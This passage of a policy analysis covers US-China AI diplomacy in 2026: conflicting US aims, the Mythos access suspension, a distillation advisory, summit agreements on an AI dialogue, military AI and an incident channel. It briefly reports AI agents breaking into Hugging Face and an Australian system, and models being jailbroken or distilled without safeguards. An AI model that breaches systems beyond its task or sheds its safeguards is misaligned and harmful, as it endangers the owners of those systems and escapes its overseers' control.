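The preparations also moved at an ordinary pace. Six months passed between the Woodside summit and the Geneva meeting, and about four between the Beijing summit and the talks in New York. The 2026 talks were late only compared with Bessent's own estimate of four to eight weeks.

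Some Americans were giving the same advice. Three weeks before Ma's trip, Ryan Hass, by then a former official, said in a Brookings podcast that both governments had to align their agendas and expectations "before they enter the room". He said the Geneva talks had failed because the governments skipped that step.

The routine explanation fits the July questions well, but it does not explain why there was still no agenda to send two months after the presidents had agreed to talk. In 2024, US officials could at least tell reporters beforehand what they planned to discuss.

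### Conflicting aims in Washington

The Trump administration wanted to keep dangerous models from third parties, preserve the American lead and punish distillation, aims that required different things from Beijing.

If Washington asked Beijing to stop DeepSeek from publishing a model that could hack banks, blocking the release would keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it would also remove a free competitor to the models that American companies sell. Chinese officials could not tell from the request alone which reason mattered more, and the Americans making it might not agree among themselves. Joint testing raises a similar problem. To stop dangerous models from spreading, the two governments need a common way to measure danger, so the Americans would have to share some of their methods with the laboratories they accuse of theft. Sanctions on those laboratories would make this sharing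 even harder.

US officials stressed different aims at different times, and US policies changed direction, as would be expected if Washington had not settled which aim came first. Fudan University collected what US officials said about chips around the May summit. Trade Representative Greer said export controls were "not a major topic". Trump then gave two contradictory answers within a minute or so. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed some sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States. The Fudan researchers thought the US government wanted both to keep its lead and to sell to the Chinese market.

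In his September statement to Axios, Bessent added another aim, "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He did not explain the phrase, but "bifurcation" usually refers to the world splitting into separate American and Chinese technologies. Export controls and sanctions encourage such a split.

Governments often negotiate despite conflicts among their own aims, but someone has to rank those aims first, and Bessent had little help with that. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI. Mythos had changed the minds of some senior officials, but many policymakers in Washington had still not asked for the talks Bessent was preparing.

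### Security measures that also hurt competitors

During the preparations, the United States also took several measures that affected AI or trade with China. The table includes curbs on imported robots and power inverters (the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid), described in The Straits Times' *US, China discuss trade, rare earths in call ahead of Xi visit*.

| Date in 2026 | US measure | Reason given | Effect on competition |
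|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Companies may submit models for government review before release | Hacking ability of new models | Slows US companies, if anyone |
| 12–30 June | Foreign nationals barred from two Anthropic models | "National security authorities" | Foreign users lose tools that some US users get back first |
| 22 July | Bessent threatens sanctions over distillation | Theft | Would cut Chinese AI companies off from US technology |
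| Late July | Curbs on foreign-made robots and inverters | "Supply chain vulnerabilities" | Amounts to a ban on Chinese products, which dominate both markets |
| 8 September | Security agencies publish an advisory on distillation | Unauthorised extraction from US models | Helps US companies shut out Chinese rivals |

Reuters reported on 4 August that the administration was drafting a ban on Chinese devices for data centres, according to a list of headlines from the Hoover Institution, a US think tank.

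Only the first measure was clearly more about safety than competition, and it was voluntary. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Three days after Trump signed that order, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. From abroad, it could be unclear whether the administration wanted more limits on AI or fewer.

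#### The June suspension

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two successors to the model that had alarmed Bessent in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States". It covered foreign employees of US companies and security teams in allied countries. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

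Within days, according to Chatham House, the European Union lost the offer of Mythos that Anthropic had made after weeks of negotiation. On 26 June the US government let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and by 1 July anyone in the world could use Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards.

The government never published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026), Anthropic described it as citing only "national security authorities". Outsiders had to guess the purpose from fragments:

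- Asia Society attributes the order on Fable 5 to fear that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would "jailbreak" the model, that is, trick it into ignoring its safeguards.
- Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China of having gained access to Mythos, according to O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*.
- The letter that withdrew the order referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The term comes from export control, where it means that goods may end up with someone who should not have them.

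All three reasons concern security, but the order restricted users by nationality, which is a poor way to find criminals. It shut out a bank's security team in London and would not have stopped an American hacker. It changed little on paper for Chinese companies, because Anthropic had blocked companies under Chinese control the year before. America's allies probably lost more, so the suspension is weak evidence of a plan to hurt Chinese competitors.

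The suspension made US policy very hard to predict. It took up half of the period in which Bessent had expected the first consultations, and Beijing's reported priorities for the talks included Mythos and American control of future releases. Any answer a US official gave on those subjects in mid-June would have been out of date by July. Chatham House attributes the reversals to "competing dynamics" in US strategy, including anxiety about Chinese access and uncertainty about what the models can do.

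#### The September advisory

The advisory of 8 September is better evidence for Chinese suspicions. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued it as a cybersecurity advisory, the format such agencies use to warn about hackers. They named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Bloomberg's *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) adds that they specified which American systems each company had copied from, and why.

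In April, a White House memo accused Chinese actors of distillation on an industrial scale but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. In September, less than two weeks before the two governments were due to meet, the agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

There is a safety argument against distillation. According to the April memo, those who distil American models deliberately remove the safeguards. If so, a company could publish a copy that hacks nearly as well as the original but refuses no requests. Stopping distillation would then help keep dangerous models from non-state actors, so these two US aims would be compatible.

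Much of the advisory, however, dealt with commercial complaints. The agencies described breaches of American companies' terms of use, and teams of Chinese developers sharing premium subscriptions to save money. In its reply the next day, the Chinese commerce ministry objected that the United States "ties the interests of individual companies and capital to national security", as translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that American companies distil Chinese models too, a point that Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) repeated for foreign readers.

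When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an open model from Z.ai, one of the six companies, helped to contain them, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. This was the kind of emergency that Washington wanted to discuss, yet within about two months US security agencies had accused Z.ai of theft.

### Nobody in charge of the subject

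Asia Society's study of the two bureaucracies argues that even willing governments would have struggled to prepare these talks. In Washington, no agency is responsible for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing AI models, but it cannot license or block them, and companies work with it voluntarily. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director have more power but deal mainly with networks and intelligence. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order.

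The June suspension illustrates the gap. The Commerce Department could block foreigners from using a model within a day, but only by using export law, which was written to control who receives American goods.

The Treasury is an odd choice to lead the talks. Asia Society says it has not traditionally been a major player in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many other agencies. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were chosen because they "are the point guys on China". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, meanwhile, led the AI discussions at the G20 summit in North Carolina. Beijing was trying to match its delegation to the subjects of the talks, but Bessent had been chosen for his role on China, so his appointment gave Chinese officials almost no indication of what the Americans wanted to discuss. It may even have misled them, since researchers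 at Fudan University had predicted in May that the dialogue would lean towards trade.

Secrecy also made US expectations hard to read. Under the June order, security agencies and CAISI would use a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A US delegation could therefore have told its counterparts that some models were dangerous without being free to disclose the threshold.

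In China, too, responsibility for AI is split among ministries, and none has a clear mandate to assess the risks of frontier models. The commerce and foreign ministries can send negotiators but cannot direct the regulators, the security services or the army. The nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, so working with it would be awkward for American officials.

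If mismatched institutions were the main obstacle, any US-China talks on AI should have run into trouble until one government reorganised. That is roughly what happened, since Asia Society blames the same mismatch for the fate of the Geneva channel. But the mismatch was there all along, so it cannot explain why the Chinese asked in July or why the two sides managed to meet in September with their bureaucracies unchanged. It better explains why Washington's aims stayed unsettled, because no office below the president had the authority to rank them. Asia Society treats distrust as the more fundamental problem.

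### Vagueness as a bargaining tactic

Negotiators sometimes hide their aims so that the other side has to make the first offer. If Bessent was doing this, he would probably have had a settled position in private and revealed it when it helped him.

Four days before the New York meeting, people familiar with the plans told Curi and Caputo that the agenda would remain "flexible" to allow discussion of a range of issues. The Fudan researchers noted that in May Bessent had called the Chinese "substantially behind" but also said they had a very advanced AI industry. They read this as preserving "tactical flexibility". He could later treat China either as a laggard that should follow American rules or as a power big enough to share responsibility.

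Washington's conduct during the rest of the summer does not look like a tactic to get the Chinese to make an offer. It kept its ideas for cooperation private until they leaked to Reuters in early September, but it publicized its harshest complaint, about distillation. Doing the reverse would have been more likely to draw an offer. The uncertainty also worked against the Americans' wish for technical experts at the talks. They had complained since 2024 that Beijing sent diplomats instead, and now Beijing could not tell which experts to send.

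A US official might call the agenda flexible as a tactic, or because colleagues had not agreed on one. Washington may well have kept it loose deliberately in the final week, since trade and rare earths were also under discussion. Disagreement within the US government is the simpler explanation for the months before that, but a tactic can't be ruled out because private positions rarely become public.

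### Suspicion and delay in Beijing

Chinese officials distrusted American motives, as Sullivan's remark about "traps" had suggested. By August, they were worried about Mythos and considering a list of countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. Chi (2026) reported in *Chinese business delegation visits US after bilateral trade video call* that Chinese experts saw continuing US "suppression moves" and wanted Washington to show sincerity. Yuyuantantian set out its conditions for the talks a month later.

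It is less clear that Beijing asked questions to stall. A government that was stalling would have welcomed an excuse to withdraw, and the September advisory offered a good one. The commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against the companies, but it did not threaten the dialogue. In the same statement, it repeated that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

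Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September weakens this test. According to The Standard, Beijing wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere before the trip, so it had reason to put up with an insult it might otherwise have used. The questions did postpone any Chinese commitment, intentionally or not, but the Americans had no agenda that China was refusing to accept.

The July questions most likely arose from the practical need to choose a delegation, and Washington most likely had no ready answer because its aims conflicted. Suspicion mainly affected how Chinese officials interpreted the silence.

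### China's aims were unclear too

The strongest objection to blaming Washington comes from Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar at CISS, who wrote that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives". As a result, she argued, the United States was shaping many of the proposed subjects and much of the international discussion. Her remark is somewhat credible because Chinese scholars in her position have little to gain from criticising their own government.

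The public record supports her. Bessent had at least named a danger and a remedy in May, though he later confused both. Beijing had confirmed that a dialogue would take place and said it should be equal and professional. The three priorities the press attributed to China came from analysts.

Chinese statements also seemed to conflict. In July Xi devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety and called for AI to remain under human control. At the end of August the cyberspace regulator warned of extreme risks from loss of control. Two weeks later the foreign ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". The positions are compatible in principle, but an American official could not have told from them whether China wanted to discuss loss of control or considered the subject an American pretext.

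Some Chinese measures also had more than one possible purpose. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The ban may have been a sensible precaution, but it also hurt an American competitor that had recently accused Alibaba of fraud.

Requests for access to American models are just as ambiguous. Chinese researchers correctly argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without using it, but Asia Society points out that in Washington this easily sounds like pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The Los Angeles Times also described an American theory that Beijing follows a familiar pattern of saying it is behind to win greater concessions.

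Washington said a great deal about its aims, much of it contradictory, while Beijing said very little. Because China had reportedly proposed a formal mechanism in May, it could not reasonably expect the United States to supply the whole agenda.

### Whether unclear aims harmed the talks

Hass, who called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", thinks unclear expectations do harm because a vague invitation leads to the wrong delegates, who then fill the time with their own government's complaints.

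Others think that a first meeting is worth having even without a clear aim. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials wanted talks for their own sake. One of them, former Beijing export control attaché Jeannette Chu, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She added that Americans who refuse to talk lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her remarks would probably not have reassured Chinese officials who read them about the purpose of the dialogue. The Fudan researchers made a gentler argument for talks, writing that the "procedural value of communication itself" matters more when the conditions for broad cooperation are missing.

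Vagueness may also have made it easier for both governments to agree to meet. Washington would probably have included distillation in a precise agenda, and Beijing would probably have included chips. Each would have refused to accept the other's topic in advance. Because neither government had put a precise agenda on paper, both could attend without having conceded anything.

The 2024 talks complicate Hass's argument. US officials set out their agenda quite clearly before Geneva, and the Chinese delegates turned to export controls anyway. In 2026 the Americans were much less clear, yet the New York meeting ended with a concrete US proposal on reporting AI incidents. Two meetings are weak evidence, especially because by the second one China had stronger models, Mythos had frightened both governments and the negotiators were more senior. But they suggest that clarity on one side is not enough.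 Hass himself recommended that the two governments align their agendas, which neither could do alone.

Governments can safely leave the results of a first meeting open, as MacCarthy and Schonander had in effect recommended. Leaving the subjects open does more damage, because governments choose whom to send based on the subjects. For example, a finance minister and a vice-premier can agree that AI accidents are dangerous without knowing how to recognise one.

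The doubt about American motives was harder to remove because it came from events outside the talks. Rao (2026), in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*, noted in mid-September that relations had sounded conciliatory for weeks while "the reality has been harsher". Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The advisory was neither, but it had much the same effect. A clearer agenda could have shown Beijing what Bessent wanted to discuss in New York, but not whether an American request to restrict a dangerous Chinese model was motivated by the danger or by competition.

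## September to December 2026: what the two governments agreed

### The New York talks

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. They had last met in person near Seoul in May, just before the Beijing summit. After several hours of talks on AI, trade and investment, Bessent told reporters the talks had been "very successful". He said the two sides had agreed to set up an AI dialogue to work towards a common understanding of goals and threats, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, spoke of a good atmosphere and said a working group would continue on Monday, but did not say whether it would cover AI or only trade.

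The one concrete proposal on AI came from the United States, which Bessent said had suggested a "notification mechanism between the two countries" for national security incidents. This was a smaller request than one Reuters had reported earlier in the month, for the two countries to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks together. Joint monitoring would require each government to show the other what it sees on its networks, whereas a notification mechanism would let each keep that information to itself until it decides to send a warning.

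Greer said that US export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. US officials had promised the same before the Geneva talks, but the Chinese delegates raised the controls anyway. In New York, the same negotiators were also discussing trade, so they could more easily discuss chips outside the AI talks. Greer's statement covers only the AI talks, and no Chinese official publicly confirmed or disputed it.

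The Chinese account, Xinhua's report as carried by China Daily, has four sentences, and only the last concerns AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Xinhua did not mention a new dialogue or a notification mechanism. For several days Bessent was therefore the only official source for both, as he had been for the AI agreement in May.

### Two texts on the Washington summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and discussed AI with Trump on the morning of the 24th. Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and should not guard against each other. He suggested that they continue the AI dialogue, jointly prevent misuse of the technology and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. This is the Chinese account, as reported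 by the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The White House published a fact sheet on the summit late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and Beijing released its own list a few hours later. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, after the fight against narcotics and before the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta.

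The table compares the passages on AI. The quotations from the US fact sheet come from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the last column paraphrases Xinhua's Chinese text.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | The two sides agree to establish a China-US AI dialogue |
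| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI | Same as the ministry's English |
| Next meeting | The next exchange "by November 2026" | The next exchange "in November 2026" | The next dialogue, in November this year |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
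| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two governments' English accounts match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology, whereas the accounts they published after Geneva had very little in common. Officials probably agreed the wording beforehand, so both governments can be held to it. The commitments are still limited. Each government wrote three sentences about the dialogue, and none mentions loss of control, non-state actors, model testing, distillation or chips. Neither president signed anything on AI, but the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

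The two governments' versions differ slightly, mostly on how far along the dialogue was. The White House described it as already existing, while Beijing described only an agreement to establish it. But both referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted New York as the first.

The date left more room for disagreement. "By November 2026" allows an earlier meeting, and Sputnik's Chinese translation of the phrase means "before November 2026". The Korea Times thought the White House was referring to the meeting that Trump and Xi had planned for November in Shenzhen. A conversation between the presidents would then fulfil the promise, but it would fit the Chinese text less well, because *xiaci duihua* ("the next dialogue") suggests another session of the dialogue itself.

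Some Chinese officials later described a broader agreement than the one in the texts. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi had suggested jointly preventing misuse during the talks on the 24th, but neither government had included this in its sentences on the dialogue. Wang therefore seems to have presented Xi's proposal as a shared decision.

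On 28 September a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered that China, as in Geneva, wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel. He added that China was willing to continue exchanges with Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue "and other channels".

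### Whether Xi accepted "super intelligence"

On 20 September, Bessent still called the new forum the "US-China AI dialogue". Five days later, the White House used "super intelligence" throughout its passage on AI and wrote that both leaders had agreed to the term. Trump then posted that Xi "seemed to like" it.

China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of Xi's reaction, and it continued to write "AI". A ministry spokesperson said on 26 September that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the spokesperson as also saying that the technology kept developing and that all parties could discuss it and "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", which implies that they had not yet reached one.

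The claim that both leaders adopted the term therefore comes only from the American account. Beijing had little to gain by publicly contradicting Trump over a word he cared about, and polite wording let it avoid doing so. Trump himself did not use the term consistently, telling Fox News two months later, "We're leading in AI by a lot."

The name could cause confusion if the dialogue turns to technical matters. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly every task, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Under the American text, an "SI incident" could be a malfunction in an ordinary model, while a researcher who didn't know the administration's usage would expect something much rarer.

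### Trump on slowing down and sharing

After the visit, Trump told reporters outside the White House that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he added that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead of China, and that it would stay ahead.

If "they" meant the Chinese government, the public record does not support his claim. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". When Ambassador Xie Feng spoke about brakes in May, he was arguing for safety checks by both countries.

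Trump was equally firm in opposing sharing. He said he "would rather not integrate" because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two years. In the spring, Amodei and a US government testing centre had put it at between six and twelve months. Trump's belief in a longer lead gives him less reason to make concessions in return for Chinese cooperation.

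His remarks also conflicted with Bessent's. Nine or ten days earlier, Bessent had told Axios that the United States was open to talks on "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", but Trump now did not want to integrate them. Both men may have been speaking loosely, and Trump did not explain what he meant by integration. An American negotiator could probably still discuss how to report accidents, because a warning does not reveal how a model works. Offering China access to Mythos or detailed testing methods would be harder after the president had ruled out opening up.

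Trump's view of regulation seemed to soften by November. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He would not accept rules that could "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he gave no example of a rule that he and Xi both supported.

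### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest official description of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He was speaking in New York at the annual gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue with China".

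Bessent gave the dialogue two purposes, to guard against shared risks and to prevent misunderstanding between "our two systems". He then described three things the two governments would do:

- They expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.
- They expected to do the same for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".
- They would set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

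Of the three items, only the channel appeared in the September texts. Bessent used the word "expect" for the other two, and no Chinese official is on record agreeing to them. The exchange on testing would be the larger step, since it would involve people who evaluate models. It also resembles what American and Chinese specialists recommended before the Beijing summit. In May, Bessent had spoken of spreading "U.S. best practices" to the world. Beijing would find it easier to accept an exchange in which both sides explain their methods.

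Bessent's description of the channel had also changed. In New York in September it was for national security incidents, and in the Washington texts it was for AI incidents of any kind. In the November speech, each nation would alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", as paraphrased in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A channel limited to each country's own models would not cover an attack by a criminal group using someone else's models. Bessent may not have intended the difference, but the two governments had published no definition that would settle which incidents the channel covers.

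His main aim in May, keeping models from non-state actors, does not appear in the published accounts of the speech. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport the day before, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

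The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He described it in three ways in the same interview:

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision made with AI, large or small |
| AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | The conduct of major actions |
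| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The order to begin a major operation |

If a commander orders a large drone attack and the drones choose their own targets, the first version of the promise is broken, because AI chose the targets without a human. Whether the second is broken depends on whether the drones' choices make the whole action "autonomous". The third is kept, because a human launched the operation. Militaries differ most on these questions, and Bessent did not address them.

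All three versions would go further than the Lima sentence of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. They would be the first US-China understanding on AI in conventional war. But they are weaker in another respect, because Biden and Xi had promised human "control", while Bessent spoke only of a human being "involved", a word that covers even an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button.

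Beijing's published account was much more general. According to Xinhua, as reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he did not refer to armed forces. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails".

### No known official text on military AI

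No official text is known to record the military point. VOA did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks. Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration with him. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes that declaration only on the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The closest thing to official American confirmation is a post on X by the White House's rapid response account, which repeats Bessent's words. The White House had not replied to The Epoch Times' questions about the agreement when Frudd's article appeared.

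Bessent is worth taking seriously because Beijing confirmed his accounts of the May and September agreements within a week. The position would also be easy for China to accept, because its November 2025 arms control white paper had already called for human control of all relevant weapons systems.

By 5 December, 15 days after the CNBC interview, China had still not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. Bessent, as treasury secretary, did not run military policy, and he may have heard Trump agree with Xi's general remark about human control and reported it as a promise about war. More probably, the presidents discussed military AI and agreed on a principle without settling what it meant. Either way, nothing in writing commits the two armed forces to anything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding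 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

In the same interview, Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead in AI and that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". The claim about attacks is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. He also said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

### Competing measures during the autumn

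Each government also tightened its own policies while the dialogue was taking shape. On 30 September, days after Xi left Washington, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The plan does not necessarily conflict with what Bessent described in November, but it makes the definition of a "major" action more important, because an autonomous drone force would carry out many smaller ones. Two Senate bills introduced in June would write human responsibility for military AI into US law, but Congress had not passed either by late November.

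On 16 October China published its own draft limits on exporting AI tools capable of hacking. The draft overlaps with Bessent's aim in May of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. But Beijing would apply such controls under its own law and for its own reasons, and could also use them against American companies that depend on Chinese technology.

A month later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Earlier US rules restricted the sale of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres in other countries and train models over the internet. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing warned that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

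The warning came two days before the presidents met, yet Beijing did not mention chips in its account of their meeting. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the omission was not surprising, because Beijing was emphasising the general direction of the relationship. But He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States had to take "concrete steps" to deal with the friction it had introduced.

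Bessent defended the new rules after Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* quotes him as saying that "the remote access has been curtailed". He also played down differences over chip restrictions between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's. Bessent led the talks with China, while Lutnick's department wrote the rules to which China objected most, so the two departments could easily work against each other, whatever their leaders thought of the policy.

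### The exchange due in November

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record that the next session of the AI dialogue took place. Neither government has published a readout or a list of delegates, and no press report describes a meeting. UDN reported that the two sides had agreed on 27 November as the date, and a Chinese state-media commentary discussed what the November round should cover. Both suggest that Beijing expected a separate meeting of officials.

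The officials may have met without announcing it, but past practice makes this unlikely. Both governments published accounts the day after the Geneva meeting, and both spoke publicly about AI within a day of the New York talks. Trump and Xi had also presented the dialogue as a result of their summit, so each government had a reason to show that it was working.

The United States may instead regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue, and the wording "by November" allows that reading. The presidents discussed AI there, but an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran cannot have gone far into testing methods or incident reporting.

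A postponement seems the most likely explanation, since the AI talks have missed dates before. The second round that Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed in August 2024 never took place, and the first meeting under Trump came about two months after the window that Bessent had given. The new chip rules, which came out 11 days before the reported date, may have made a meeting less attractive to Beijing. No official has given an explanation.

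Trade talks moved faster. The presidents had agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and it first met on 13 November, by video. China's commerce ministry said that the board's working group on agriculture would hold its first meeting soon. The board deals with tariffs on US$30 billion of goods in each direction, which trade officials on both sides know how to do. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy.

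There is no sign that the incident channel has opened, although both governments agreed in September to establish it. By the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. The day after the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026) had already noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

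Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami. Both leaders confirmed the plan in Washington, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It would be their fourth meeting of the year and the last planned before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so trade will probably take up much of it. Sun Chenghao of CISS told The Straits Times that the test of the summits was whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. Setting a date for the missing AI session would be the simplest evidence that they can.

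## How a channel for reporting AI incidents could work

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the US and China had not announced who would staff their channel for AI incidents or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel matters most when a malfunctioning foreign AI agent looks like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other may retaliate before they can tell a malfunction from an attack.

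A warning starts when a company notices an AI incident and reports it to its own government. That government judges how serious the incident is, then notifies the other government and waits for a reply.

### Noticing the incident

The developer usually has the best evidence, because its logs record the task it gave the agent and what the agent did next, but the logs only help if someone reads them. OpenAI found the Australian breach almost two months after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

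The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what other people do with it on their own computers, and many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. In October Bessent said of Chinese officials, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", as quoted in The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. If he is right, Beijing would often learn about misuse of these models no sooner than Washington would.

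### Reporting it at home

Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. American AI developers' reporting duties come from state laws, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. China has general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which its cyberspace regulator issued in September 2025.

| | California | New York | China |
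|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | November 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Operators of networks in China |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure; four hours for most others |
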